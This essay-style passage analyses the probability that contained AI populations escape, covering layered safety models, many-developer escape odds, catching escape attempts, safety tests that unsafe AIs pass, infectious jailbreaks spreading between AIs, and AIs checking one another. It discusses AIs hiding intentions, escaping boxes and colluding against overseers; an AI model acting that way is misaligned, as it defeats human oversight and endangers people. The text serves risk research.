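Containment is only one of several things that might prevent a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity by asking what could save it. They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, and they look a few thousand years ahead. They use the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Their four layers are:

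- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AIs that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Boxes would mainly help with oversight. To get the chance of destruction, the authors multiply the chances that each layer fails, and they estimate each chance on the assumption that all the earlier layers have already failed. This lets them avoid assuming that the layers are independent. The paper works through several sets of guesses:

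| Outlook | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

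Disagreements about each layer compound when the failure probabilities are multiplied. The pessimist thinks each of the four layers is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and so thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely. The authors reject the strong optimist's figures because they see serious obstacles to every layer. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance of saving us needs alignment and oversight together to work more than 75 percent of the time to keep the risk below 5 percent.

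In this model, better containment is worth most to people who have little faith in the other layers. If it adds ten percentage points to the chance that oversight works, the chance of destruction falls from 6.25 to 5 percent for the moderate optimist. For the pessimist, it falls from 65.6 to 58.3 percent, a drop almost six times as large. The authors expect little from oversight because it depends on fallible people and equipment, and must last for thousands of years and cope with every new ability that AIs acquire.

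The method works only if people estimate each layer's chances as if the earlier ones had failed, and Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks this is easy to get wrong. People will probably use AI to oversee AI. If alignment has failed, they can't trust their AI overseers, so any oversight that depends on them has failed too. For the moderate optimist, Grossi supposes that half the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI. Oversight then works only 25 percent of the time once alignment has failed, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. If a further form of oversight depends on a research ban, and all three forms are equally likely, the chance is 10.4 percent. These splits are as arbitrary as the original 50 percent, but they show that people underestimate the chance of destruction when they count the same protection twice.

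The model can also overstate the risk. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that humanity might survive in some way that nobody has considered, so the result is an upper bound. For example, a fifth layer with a 50 percent chance of working would halve every figure in the table's last column. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away. But most people know those reasons well from experience, and nobody has experience of a civilization surviving superintelligence.

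### The doomed climber

The argument so far has assumed that containment does no harm even if it eventually fails. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) takes this view, predicting that confinement will "at best" "only delay the full outbreak of problems". But *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) argues that delay could make things worse.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so anyone who hands it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. The argument about AI has the same form:

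1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The authors suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

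It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. Containment keeps *p*, the chance of escape, low for a while, but *c*, the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, rises as the contained AIs grow stronger. The argument is meant as a puzzle for anyone who finds this conclusion repugnant. It is not meant to cover measures such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which don't make scalpels more dangerous.

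Optimists deny the first premise because they think safety could improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. One reply is that safety measures always depend on fallible people and machines. Safety also takes precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage almost at random. Even if safety usually stays ahead, it may briefly fall behind, and that could be enough for a failure. These are good reasons to expect a failure, though they don't make one certain.

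However, the argument doesn't need certainty. Suppose that an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end AI development for good, while containment would prevent that failure but allow AI to become 20 times as dangerous. A later failure would then kill 200,000 people. Containment reduces the expected number of deaths only if the chance of that later failure is below 5 percent.

The assumption that the early failure ends development matters far more. It comes from the second premise, under which the whole future is judged by the first failure alone. That makes sense for the climber, whose first fall ends the climb, but AI development could continue after a disaster. If it would have continued exactly as before, containment saves 10,000 lives without causing any extra deaths. If an early disaster would only have made the later one less likely, containment does net harm only if it raises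 the chance of the later disaster by more than five percentage points.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a similar objection. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but 430,000 people die instead of 432,000, so clearly we should save it. They agree, but reply that in the case of AI the later disasters are not certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing an early AI disaster might also bring the final one closer, if AI then looked safe enough to attract more investment. They concede that the overall effect of safety measures is complicated.

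If the later disaster is extinction, even a tiny change in its probability matters. Ten thousand lives are about one 800,000th of the world's population. Counting only lives, preventing an accident of that size would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of extinction by even one in 100,000, and a great deal of good if it lowered that chance by the same amount. The four premises don't establish the size or direction of the effect. Containment might make developers bolder, but it might also give them time to learn how to build safer AIs.

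Whether containment helps developers build more dangerous AIs depends on what they would do without it. If they would refuse to build a stronger AI until they could confine it, containment enables them to go ahead. If they would build it anyway, containment only protects people. A commenter on LessWrong argued for the second case, saying that developers seem to be rushing ahead even though they have no promising ways to align their AIs. Another objected that the main measure many safety advocates want is a pause, which would stop developers from building stronger AIs.

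Containment can also reduce the damage from a failure by limiting what a misbehaving AI can reach. The authors call this mitigation, and they object to ordinary mitigation only if it speeds up development. They allow that a measure that both prevents failures and reduces their damage might be a good idea, comparing it to handles fixed to the rock that a climber can grab as she falls, even if she climbs higher because of them. But they doubt that any mitigation could be reliable enough against the most powerful AIs.

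### Warnings without disasters

*AI Survival Stories* raises the related worry that preventing an accident can also prevent the ban on AI development it might have caused. In one of its scenarios, an AI tries to destroy a small city in 2030, and a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody demands a halt to AI development. In 2040, a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

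Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend that safety advocates prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban. In their reply to critics, they clarify that they don't mean causing accidents or standing by while they happen. They also suggest that a near-accident might be enough, which gives containment an advantage over chalk. A failed escape attempt by a contained AI can alarm people without anyone getting hurt, if the keepers notice it and tell others.

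*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, but placing the shutdown button outside an inner sandbox that a sufficiently capable AI could break. The breakout then serves as a warning. According to an informal theorem in the paper, developers who follow the plan will never create an AI with a given set of dangerous abilities, as long as four conditions hold. An AI approaching those abilities must be able to break the inner sandbox. Abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to finish testing such an AI before they try a more powerful one. The AI must press the button as soon as it can. The developers must then immediately stop building stronger AIs.

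*AI Survival Stories* admits that these are strong assumptions, and that people might press ahead even after a warning. The history it cites is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the age of the airship, but cars keep getting bigger even though car accidents kill over a million people a year.

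## The view that more AI populations make an escape more likely

If many developers each run their own AI population, every population has to stay contained. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) say people frequently forget that making only some AIs safe is not enough. They argue that any plan to prevent a catastrophe has to ensure that most AIs, and perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do great harm.

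### The chance of at least one escape

Suppose that *N* populations run for a year and that each has the same chance *p* of escaping. Each then has a chance of 1 − *p* of staying in its box. If the populations are independent, so that one escape makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that they all stay is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

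With invented values of *p*, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of escape per population | 10 populations | 100 populations | 1,000 populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the total chance of an escape is small, it is roughly *N* times *p*, where *N* is the number of populations and *p* is the chance that any one of them escapes. To keep the total at 1 percent with 100 populations, the keepers need to get *p* down to about 0.01 percent, so each box has to be about 100 times as safe as it would need to be if there were only one.

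The formula is ordinary probability theory, and other fields already use it. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) applies it to laboratories that make flu viruses more contagious. US records covering 2,044 laboratory-years included four staff infections that went undetected or unreported, which suggests that each laboratory has about a 0.2 percent chance of an escape per year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have an 18 percent chance of at least one escape. The chance rises to 91 percent with a more pessimistic yearly figure of 2.4 percent per laboratory, which Klotz and Sylvester derived from a government assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas.

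An escaped virus or AI doesn't always cause a catastrophe. Klotz and Sylvester estimate a 1 to 30 percent chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. Their high figures together imply a 27 percent chance of a pandemic, and their low ones about 0.2 percent. The formula gives unreliable results when the estimates of *p* and *c* (the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe) are poor.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give the same formula for a company that runs many AI systems, but they call it naive. It assumes that every system is equally risky, that failures are independent and that nobody reacts to a failed attempt. All three assumptions are wrong in practice, and correcting them can raise or lower the result substantially.

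### The least careful developer

If some developers are more careful than others, the chance that no AIs escape is the product of each developer's chance of containing its AIs. If nine developers each have a 0.1 percent risk of an escape and a tenth developer has a 20 percent risk, the chance of at least one escape is 20.7 percent. If the nine careful developers made their boxes perfect, that chance would fall only to 20 percent. If the careless developer halved its risk instead, the chance would fall to 10.8 percent.

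A larger group of developers is also more likely to include an extremely careless one. If one developer in 20 uses no box, a group of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one such developer, and a group of 50 has a 92 percent chance.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to combine for a disaster to happen. In their tree, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions are all met, including the failure of containment. People can therefore prevent a catastrophe from a single project by blocking any one condition, but with many projects they have to block at least one in each. Barrett and Baum discuss review boards that would steer researchers away from risky work, but note that a board might have no power over research in other countries and might miss secret projects.

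Competition can raise *p* as well as *N*. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an argument by the economist James Miller that the more developers there are, the more risks they all take, since each reasons that a rival might take the same risk first. If the number of developers doubles from 10 to 20 and each still has a 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one escape rises from 9.6 to 18 percent. If the extra competition also doubles each developer's risk, the chance of at least one escape rises to 33 percent.

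*The AGI Containment Problem* recommends containment with low overhead, which some of the careless developers might adopt. Sotala and Yampolskiy also favour cheap, ready-made containment software, but they worry that research teams might then think they had done their duty and neglect other precautions.

Cannell hopes instead that the first developer of a safe AI will pull ahead so quickly that its rivals, including careless ones, no longer matter. This requires the careful developer to finish first, even though a careless developer can save time by skipping tests in simulated worlds.

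### Flaws in common

Ready-made containment software would reduce the risk from careless developers, but if everyone used the same package, one bug in it could allow escapes from every box.

If populations share the same potential flaws, an escape is less likely than if their risks are independent, but more populations tend to escape when one does. Suppose the software shared by 100 populations has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, each population has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and if it doesn't, none can escape. Each population's overall risk is still 1 percent, and the expected number of escapes is still one. But the chance of at least one escape is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent for independent populations. When escapes do happen, about ten populations escape on average.

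Whether this is an improvement depends on how much more dangerous it is for many populations to escape than for one. If one escaped population is as dangerous as ten, the shared flaw is much safer. But people who could deal with one or two escaped populations might be overwhelmed by ten. In this example, the shared flaw is more dangerous if a mass escape is more than about six times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the smaller escapes that independent populations would produce.

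The AIs themselves can also share flaws, because developers tend to copy whatever works. The LessWrong post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if advanced AIs are built alike, the goals of the first one, safe or not, will be a good guide to the goals of those that follow. If the first one wants to escape, most of the others probably do too, and adding populations then adds more AIs that are trying to get out.

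Uncertainty about *p* has the same effect on the calculation as a shared flaw. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that *p* is 0.01 percent, but think there is a 10 percent chance that this kind of box is much worse than it looks and *p* is 10 percent. The boxes are either all good or all bad, so the engineers should calculate the chance of at least one escape among 100 populations in each case, then average the two results using those probabilities. That gives 11 percent, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the pessimistic case. If they instead averaged *p* first, to about 1 percent, and put that into the formula, they would get 64 percent, which is too high.

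Experts can disagree by much more than this. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes two estimates of the chance that work on dangerous viruses will cause a pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used data on laboratory infections to estimate a chance of 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. For anyone who takes both estimates seriously, the estimated total risk from many laboratories depends almost entirely on how much they trust the higher one.

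### Speed and long runs

A simulation that runs fast gives its inhabitants more time to escape in each calendar year. Let *h* be the hazard, the rate at which a population escapes per year of its own time. If the simulation runs at *s* times real time for *T* calendar years, each population lives through *s* × *T* years. With a constant hazard and *N* independent populations, the chance of at least one escape is

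1 − exp(−*h* × *s* × *T* × *N*)

where exp is the exponential function. With a hazard of 0.1 percent per inside year, ten populations have a 1 percent chance of at least one escape during a calendar year in real time. At ten times real time it is 9.5 percent, at a hundred times 63 percent, and at a thousand times over 99.99 percent. Under these assumptions, one population at a hundred times real time is exactly as risky as a hundred populations in real time.

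One long run is riskier than many short runs with the same total length if a population gets better at escaping as it gains experience. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the population's age. The accumulated hazard then grows with the square of the run's length, so one population that lives for 100 years accumulates 100 times as much hazard as 100 populations that live for one year each. Keepers who want a lot of data might therefore be safer with many short runs, like Cannell's, than with one long run.

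Some dangers depend on calendar time instead. An engineer who sometimes leaves a computer badly configured won't do so more often because the simulation is running faster. If *a* is the hazard per calendar year from causes like this, the chance of at least one escape becomes

1 − exp(−(*a* + *h* × *s*) × *T* × *N*)

Running a simulation faster can make containment safer. If the keepers need to observe 1,000 years of simulated time, the hazard from those years is the same at any speed, but a faster simulation finishes sooner and leaves less time for human mistakes. Speed adds to the danger when the keepers use it to run more history than they otherwise would.

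Running the simulation faster also gives people less chance to intervene. Spigler warns that even moderate speed-ups would make it hard to track what is happening inside the simulation. If the keepers need one day to notice and understand a problem, AIs running at a thousand times real time will have had almost three years to act on it.

### Escapes that cause other escapes

An AI that escapes might help other AIs escape or corrupt them. Let *r* be the average number of further escapes that each escape causes. If *r* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and each initial escape leads to an average of 1 / (1 − *r*) escapes in total, counting itself, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, escapes can multiply until somebody stops them or few populations remain contained. With *r* at 2, a single escape would lead on average to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round,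 if there were enough populations.

None of this changes the chance that at least one population escapes, because one still has to escape first. Contagion affects how many follow, so it probably raises *c*.

Even with *r* well above 1, a chain may die out early by luck. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulates outbreaks that begin when one laboratory worker catches a virus like the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. Each infected person infected about two others early in an outbreak, but in a simulated community of 1,000 people, only 42 percent of these accidents led to 50 or more infections within 100 days. Testing the laboratory's staff weekly and isolating those who tested positive reduced this to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how well the tests worked and how quickly isolation followed.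 Testing five times a week reduced it to between 12 and 19 percent. People can therefore still prevent much of the harm after containment has failed if they find out quickly.

Bad behaviour might also spread between AIs that are still in their boxes. Clymer and colleagues discuss infectious jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI ignore its safety training and pass the same input on to other AIs. They also consider whether an idea could spread through a group of AIs, much as ideologies have spread through human societies, and lead them to stop obeying people. Both would be most dangerous if the affected AIs behaved normally for a long time before misbehaving. Developers could limit the spread by restricting communication between AIs, making sure they don't all have the same vulnerabilities, and quarantining any that start to misbehave.

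Populations that can't communicate at all are protected from this kind of contagion, which is a good reason to keep them apart. An AI that reached the internet could spread very fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of Slammer, a computer worm that infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Testing people once a week can slow an epidemic that takes months, but people could do little about one that spread as fast as Slammer.

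### Learning from failed attempts

The simple formula also leaves out what developers do when they catch an AI trying to escape. Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy under which a company withdraws all its AIs after one clear and competent attempt, and doesn't use them again until it has made a new case that they are safe. The company then has a disaster only if some attempt succeeds before it catches one. If the attempts are independent and continue until one of these things happens, the chance of that is

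P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose that 1 percent of attempts succeed, the company catches 9 percent, and the other 90 percent fail unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one is 10 percent, whether a hundred AIs are waiting to try or a thousand. If nobody reacted to failures, a hundred attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success.

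This protection is much weaker when developers compete. If each of ten companies reacts only to attempts by its own AIs, each has a 10 percent chance of a successful escape, and the chance of at least one escape is 65 percent. To keep the total at 10 percent, all ten would have to stop when any one of them caught an attempt. Companies would have to tell their rivals about the attempts they caught, and the rivals would have to believe that the same thing could happen to them.

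Clymer and colleagues add that the attempts are not really independent. AIs that fail unnoticed may learn about the developers' defences and do better next time. If many AIs act at once, one may succeed before the developers can respond. In either case the true risk is higher than the 10 percent in the example.

### Testing until something passes

A company that withdraws an AI after a failed escape attempt will probably change the design and test it again. This cycle worried Millidge more than a sudden breakout. Each adjustment may only bring the design closer to one whose faults the tests cannot detect. Statisticians face the same problem when they try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

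Most of the AIs that pass a safety test can be unsafe even if the test catches 95 percent of unsafe ones. Suppose that only 1 percent of candidates are safe, and that all of the safe ones pass, along with 5 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 safe ones and 495 unsafe ones pass, so about 83 percent of those that pass are unsafe. If the developers were skilled enough that half of the candidates were safe, only about 5 percent of those that passed the same test would be unsafe. We therefore learn little from a good result unless we also know how many designs the developers tried and how likely each was to be safe.

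The team could save a second test for the end. If it also misses 5 percent of unsafe AIs, and misses them independently of the first test, the share of unsafe AIs among those that pass both falls from 83 to 20 percent. The improvement is smaller if the two tests have the same blind spots, and it gradually disappears if the team goes back to adjusting the design whenever an AI fails the second test.

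Rival companies can collectively have the same problem even if none of them repeats a test. If 20 companies each build one unsafe AI and test it once, with tests that miss 5 percent of unsafe AIs, the formula for escapes gives a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 AIs will pass. A company whose AI passes can truthfully say that it tested the AI only once and that its test catches 95 percent of unsafe AIs. It has no reason to think the AI passed by luck unless it hears about the other 19 results.

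Choosing the best of many designs causes a milder version of the problem. If 100 designs are equally altruistic and their scores differ only by normally distributed random errors, the top score will be on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Extra populations can help here, because averaging the scores of 100 independent populations from each design shrinks the random errors to a tenth of their size. But averaging can't correct a test that is wrong in the same way every time.

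### When the most optimistic developer decides

Someone has to decide whether an AI that has passed its tests is safe enough to release. When several developers can each make that decision alone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can end badly even if every developer wants only what is best for humanity. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who in 1859 thought that a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

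In their model, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each person's estimate is that value plus a random error, and a person acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, so that acting is a mistake, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that the action is good. The chance that at least one person acts follows the same formula as the chance of an escape, and is about 50 percent for four people, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. With AI, the action could be releasing a confined population, connecting it to the internet or deciding that it doesn't need a box.

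Developers who understood this could demand stronger evidence when more of them were able to act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a case in which good and bad actions are equally common. If only one person can act, that person should do so on any estimate of the action's value above zero. If two people can, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. They don't need to communicate, but they need to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and developers working in secret may not know that.

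Voting works better if everyone accepts the result. With five people who each have a 16 percent chance of being wrong, a majority makes the mistake only about 3 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when any one of them can act alone. Scientists have waited for a joint decision before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop some genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the risks together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for the work.

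However, a vote among AI developers would be biased. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. Researchers who refused to build powerful AI because they thought it too dangerous would not get a vote, since they would have no confined AI to release. The vote would also be pointless if a developer took part but planned to ignore an unwelcome result.

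The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential, so some extra boldness was useful.

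History is a weak guide to releasing a superintelligence. Societies survived the mistakes of people who acted alone because those mistakes did limited damage. The historical record couldn't include a mistake that ended humanity, because nobody would be alive to read it. The historical argument for letting people experiment is much stronger for a weak AI that its keepers could easily shut down.

### If the first escape is a weak one

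A high chance that at least one AI will escape is less alarming if most of the AIs that might escape could do little harm. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories reported 11 staff infections with dangerous germs and toxins between 2004 and 2010. None of the infected workers died or infected anyone else.

A small minority of populations may account for most of the risk of catastrophe. Imagine 90 weak populations and ten strong ones in better boxes. Each weak population has a 2 percent chance of escaping this year and, if it escapes, a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. For each strong population, those chances are 0.5 percent and 10 percent. The chance of at least one escape is 85 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe is only about 0.5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the strong populations. Adding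 another 90 weak populations would raise the chance of an escape to 97 percent but hardly affect the chance of a catastrophe.

The example assumes that strong AIs have better boxes, which more than make up for the AIs' greater skill. If strong AIs escaped as often as weak ones, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 2 percent. Weak AIs may well come first, but their share of the total will shrink as the technology improves and spreads.

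A harmless escape could also lead people to act before a harmful one happens. In the example, the weak populations produce 1.8 escapes a year on average and the strong ones 0.05, so the chance that a strong population escapes first is about 3 percent. If everyone stopped running AIs for good after the first escape of any kind, the total chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.3 percent, instead of 0.5 percent every year. Adding weak populations would then lower the risk, because the warning would come sooner.

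Competing populations may be more likely to give such warnings. An AI that expects a stronger one with different goals to appear soon risks losing its chance if it waits until it is sure of success, so it may try to escape too early and fail. If the AIs are all very similar, they may hold back until they can succeed together, and there may be no warning. A commenter on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* doubts that similarity would have this effect. The commenter agrees that sudden jumps in what AIs can do would mean fewer warnings, but sees no reason why similarity alone should cause such jumps. A group of similar AIs could become dangerous as gradually as a single AI, and reveal itself through small failures along the way.

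Warnings help only if people reduce the risk afterwards. Biological laboratories have had several warnings, including a smallpox outbreak linked to the University of Birmingham and escapes of the SARS virus in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The number of laboratories at the highest biosafety level still grew. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a worldwide total of 38, from data collected in 2010 and 2011. By 2023, according to Cohen and colleagues, 51 were in operation, three more were under construction and 15 were planned. The risk per laboratory would have had to fall by about a quarter for the total risk to stay the same.

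## The view that separately developed AIs can keep one another in check

Each extra population adds another chance of escape, but its AIs may also be able to expose or stop AIs elsewhere that go wrong. On this view, many AIs of similar strength are safer than one, because any AI that turned against people would face all the others. This depends largely on AIs from different developers failing at different times and in different ways.

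### Comparing answers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a check of this kind for AIs that only answer questions, since such an AI might choose its answers to manipulate people. He suggested building several with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all the AIs agreed on it. He expected this to reduce the danger only slightly.

The idea assumes that there are many more ways to lie than to tell the truth. AIs that can't communicate will agree if they all answer honestly, but a dishonest one has to guess which lie the others would choose. This works best for questions with a single short answer. If people asked for an economic plan, even honest AIs would write different ones, so comparing the plans wouldn't reveal whether any of the AIs was dishonest.

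People could instead accept the majority's answer. Suppose three AIs each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. Now suppose that half of each AI's errors come from a shared cause, so that all three are wrong together on 5 percent of questions. On the other 95 percent, each errs independently about 5.3 percent of the time, which brings its total to 10 percent. The majority is then wrong about 5.8 percent of the time.

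| Errors | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half from a shared cause | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Always coincide | 10% | 10% |

A shared cause of error weakens Bostrom's rule even more. If the errors are independent, the AIs agree on a wrong answer once in 1,000 questions. They also disagree on 27 percent of questions, and people get no answer to those. With the shared cause, they agree on a wrong answer once in 20 questions. Adding AIs doesn't solve this, because the shared cause keeps the majority's error rate at 5 percent or higher. If errors are independent, the majority's error rate with nine AIs is 0.09 percent.

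### Stopping an AI that goes wrong

AIs might also act against one that gets out of control. Chalmers mentions this possibility when discussing what might prevent an intelligence explosion. He grants that the first AI more intelligent than any human (an "AI+") may be enough to start an explosion if it strongly wants to build better successors, but says that a later one "may be subject to controls from other AI+". He adds that whether a single AI+ would be enough depends on the motives and abilities of future systems, which are hard to predict.

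The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* models the idea mathematically. In the model, a developer runs many instances of a superhuman AI, each serving a different person, so that the rest can shut down any that goes wrong. Each AI has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution, and some chance of turning against humanity. The others can stop an AI that turns only if their combined strength exceeds its capability. The essay calls a failure to stop it a catastrophe.

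Whether separately developed AIs can keep one another in check depends on how well they cooperate. If they can't cooperate at all, an AI can be held back only by the strongest of the others, so the most capable AI can always escape. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that this one AI goes wrong, however many others there are. If more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong, adding AIs makes catastrophe more likely, because it tends to raise the capability of the strongest. If the AIs cooperate perfectly, their strengths add up, and a large number of them can make catastrophe very unlikely.

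Between these extremes, the model divides the total strength of a team of *M* AIs by *M*^*g*, where *g* sets how much strength the team loses by working together. With *g* at 0.5, nine AIs of strength 1 have a combined strength of 9 / 3, or 3. The essay also assumes that escaping is probably easier than catching an escapee, because an AI can hide its intentions until the best moment. Its middle guess multiplies the team's strength by about 0.37, which leaves the nine AIs with 1.1, barely enough to stop a tenth AI of strength 1.

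The essay then tries a range of guesses for each quantity, with an average 5 percent chance that any one AI goes wrong. While the AIs are still fairly close in capability, the chance of catastrophe is, with 95 percent confidence, 15 percent or less if there are ten AIs and 1 percent or less if there are 200. Under the same guesses, the chance for a single AI with nothing to restrain it is also 15 percent or less, with the same confidence, so the figure for ten doesn't show that they are safer than one.

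The outlook worsens if each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, because the gaps between AIs then widen over time. The strongest of 200 AIs is typically about 1.4 times as capable as the second strongest in the essay's early scenario, and nearly three times as capable in its later one. In the later scenario, the risk of catastrophe is still quite likely to exceed 10 percent. The essay recommends redundancy for the early days of superhuman AI but predicts that it will become less effective, perhaps quickly.

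The model leaves out the possibility that several AIs go wrong and help one another. This omission is serious when the AIs are instances of the same AI, since a flaw that turns one against people could easily turn them all. In an invented example, nine equally strong AIs each have an independent 5 percent chance of going wrong, and people are safe as long as most of them don't. The chance that five or more go wrong is about 1 in 30,000. Adding a 1 percent chance of a flaw that makes all nine go wrong raises the risk to about 300 times that level.

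### How often different AIs make the same mistakes

Separate development may not prevent AIs from sharing flaws. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving many language models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

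Models from the same company agreed only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

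Such agreement doesn't always reveal a shared weakness. Models may choose the same wrong option because it is more tempting than the others. Some official answers are also mistaken, so several good models may lose marks for the same correct answer. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, since better models make fewer real mistakes and faults in the test account for a larger share of their apparent ones.

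Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. After they corrected for chance agreement, the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

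Choosing AIs that differ more may help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models ten sets of test questions. To account for wrong answers that many models tend to give, they compared each pair's shared mistakes with those of the other models. They estimated how different two models were by compressing their responses to unrelated, open-ended requests, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the most different.

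That is a drop of almost half, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance. Differences in the meaning of the models' responses predicted almost nothing. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that a team chosen this way would be safer. But it does show that adding an AI from a second company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

### When every model fails

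Measuring how often pairs of AIs fail together isn't enough to determine how often a whole group does. For example, three AIs could each get half of all questions wrong in different ways. In one case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong on a separate quarter. In another, each AI is wrong alone on a separate quarter of the questions, and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter. In both cases, any two AIs are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the second case and on none in the first.

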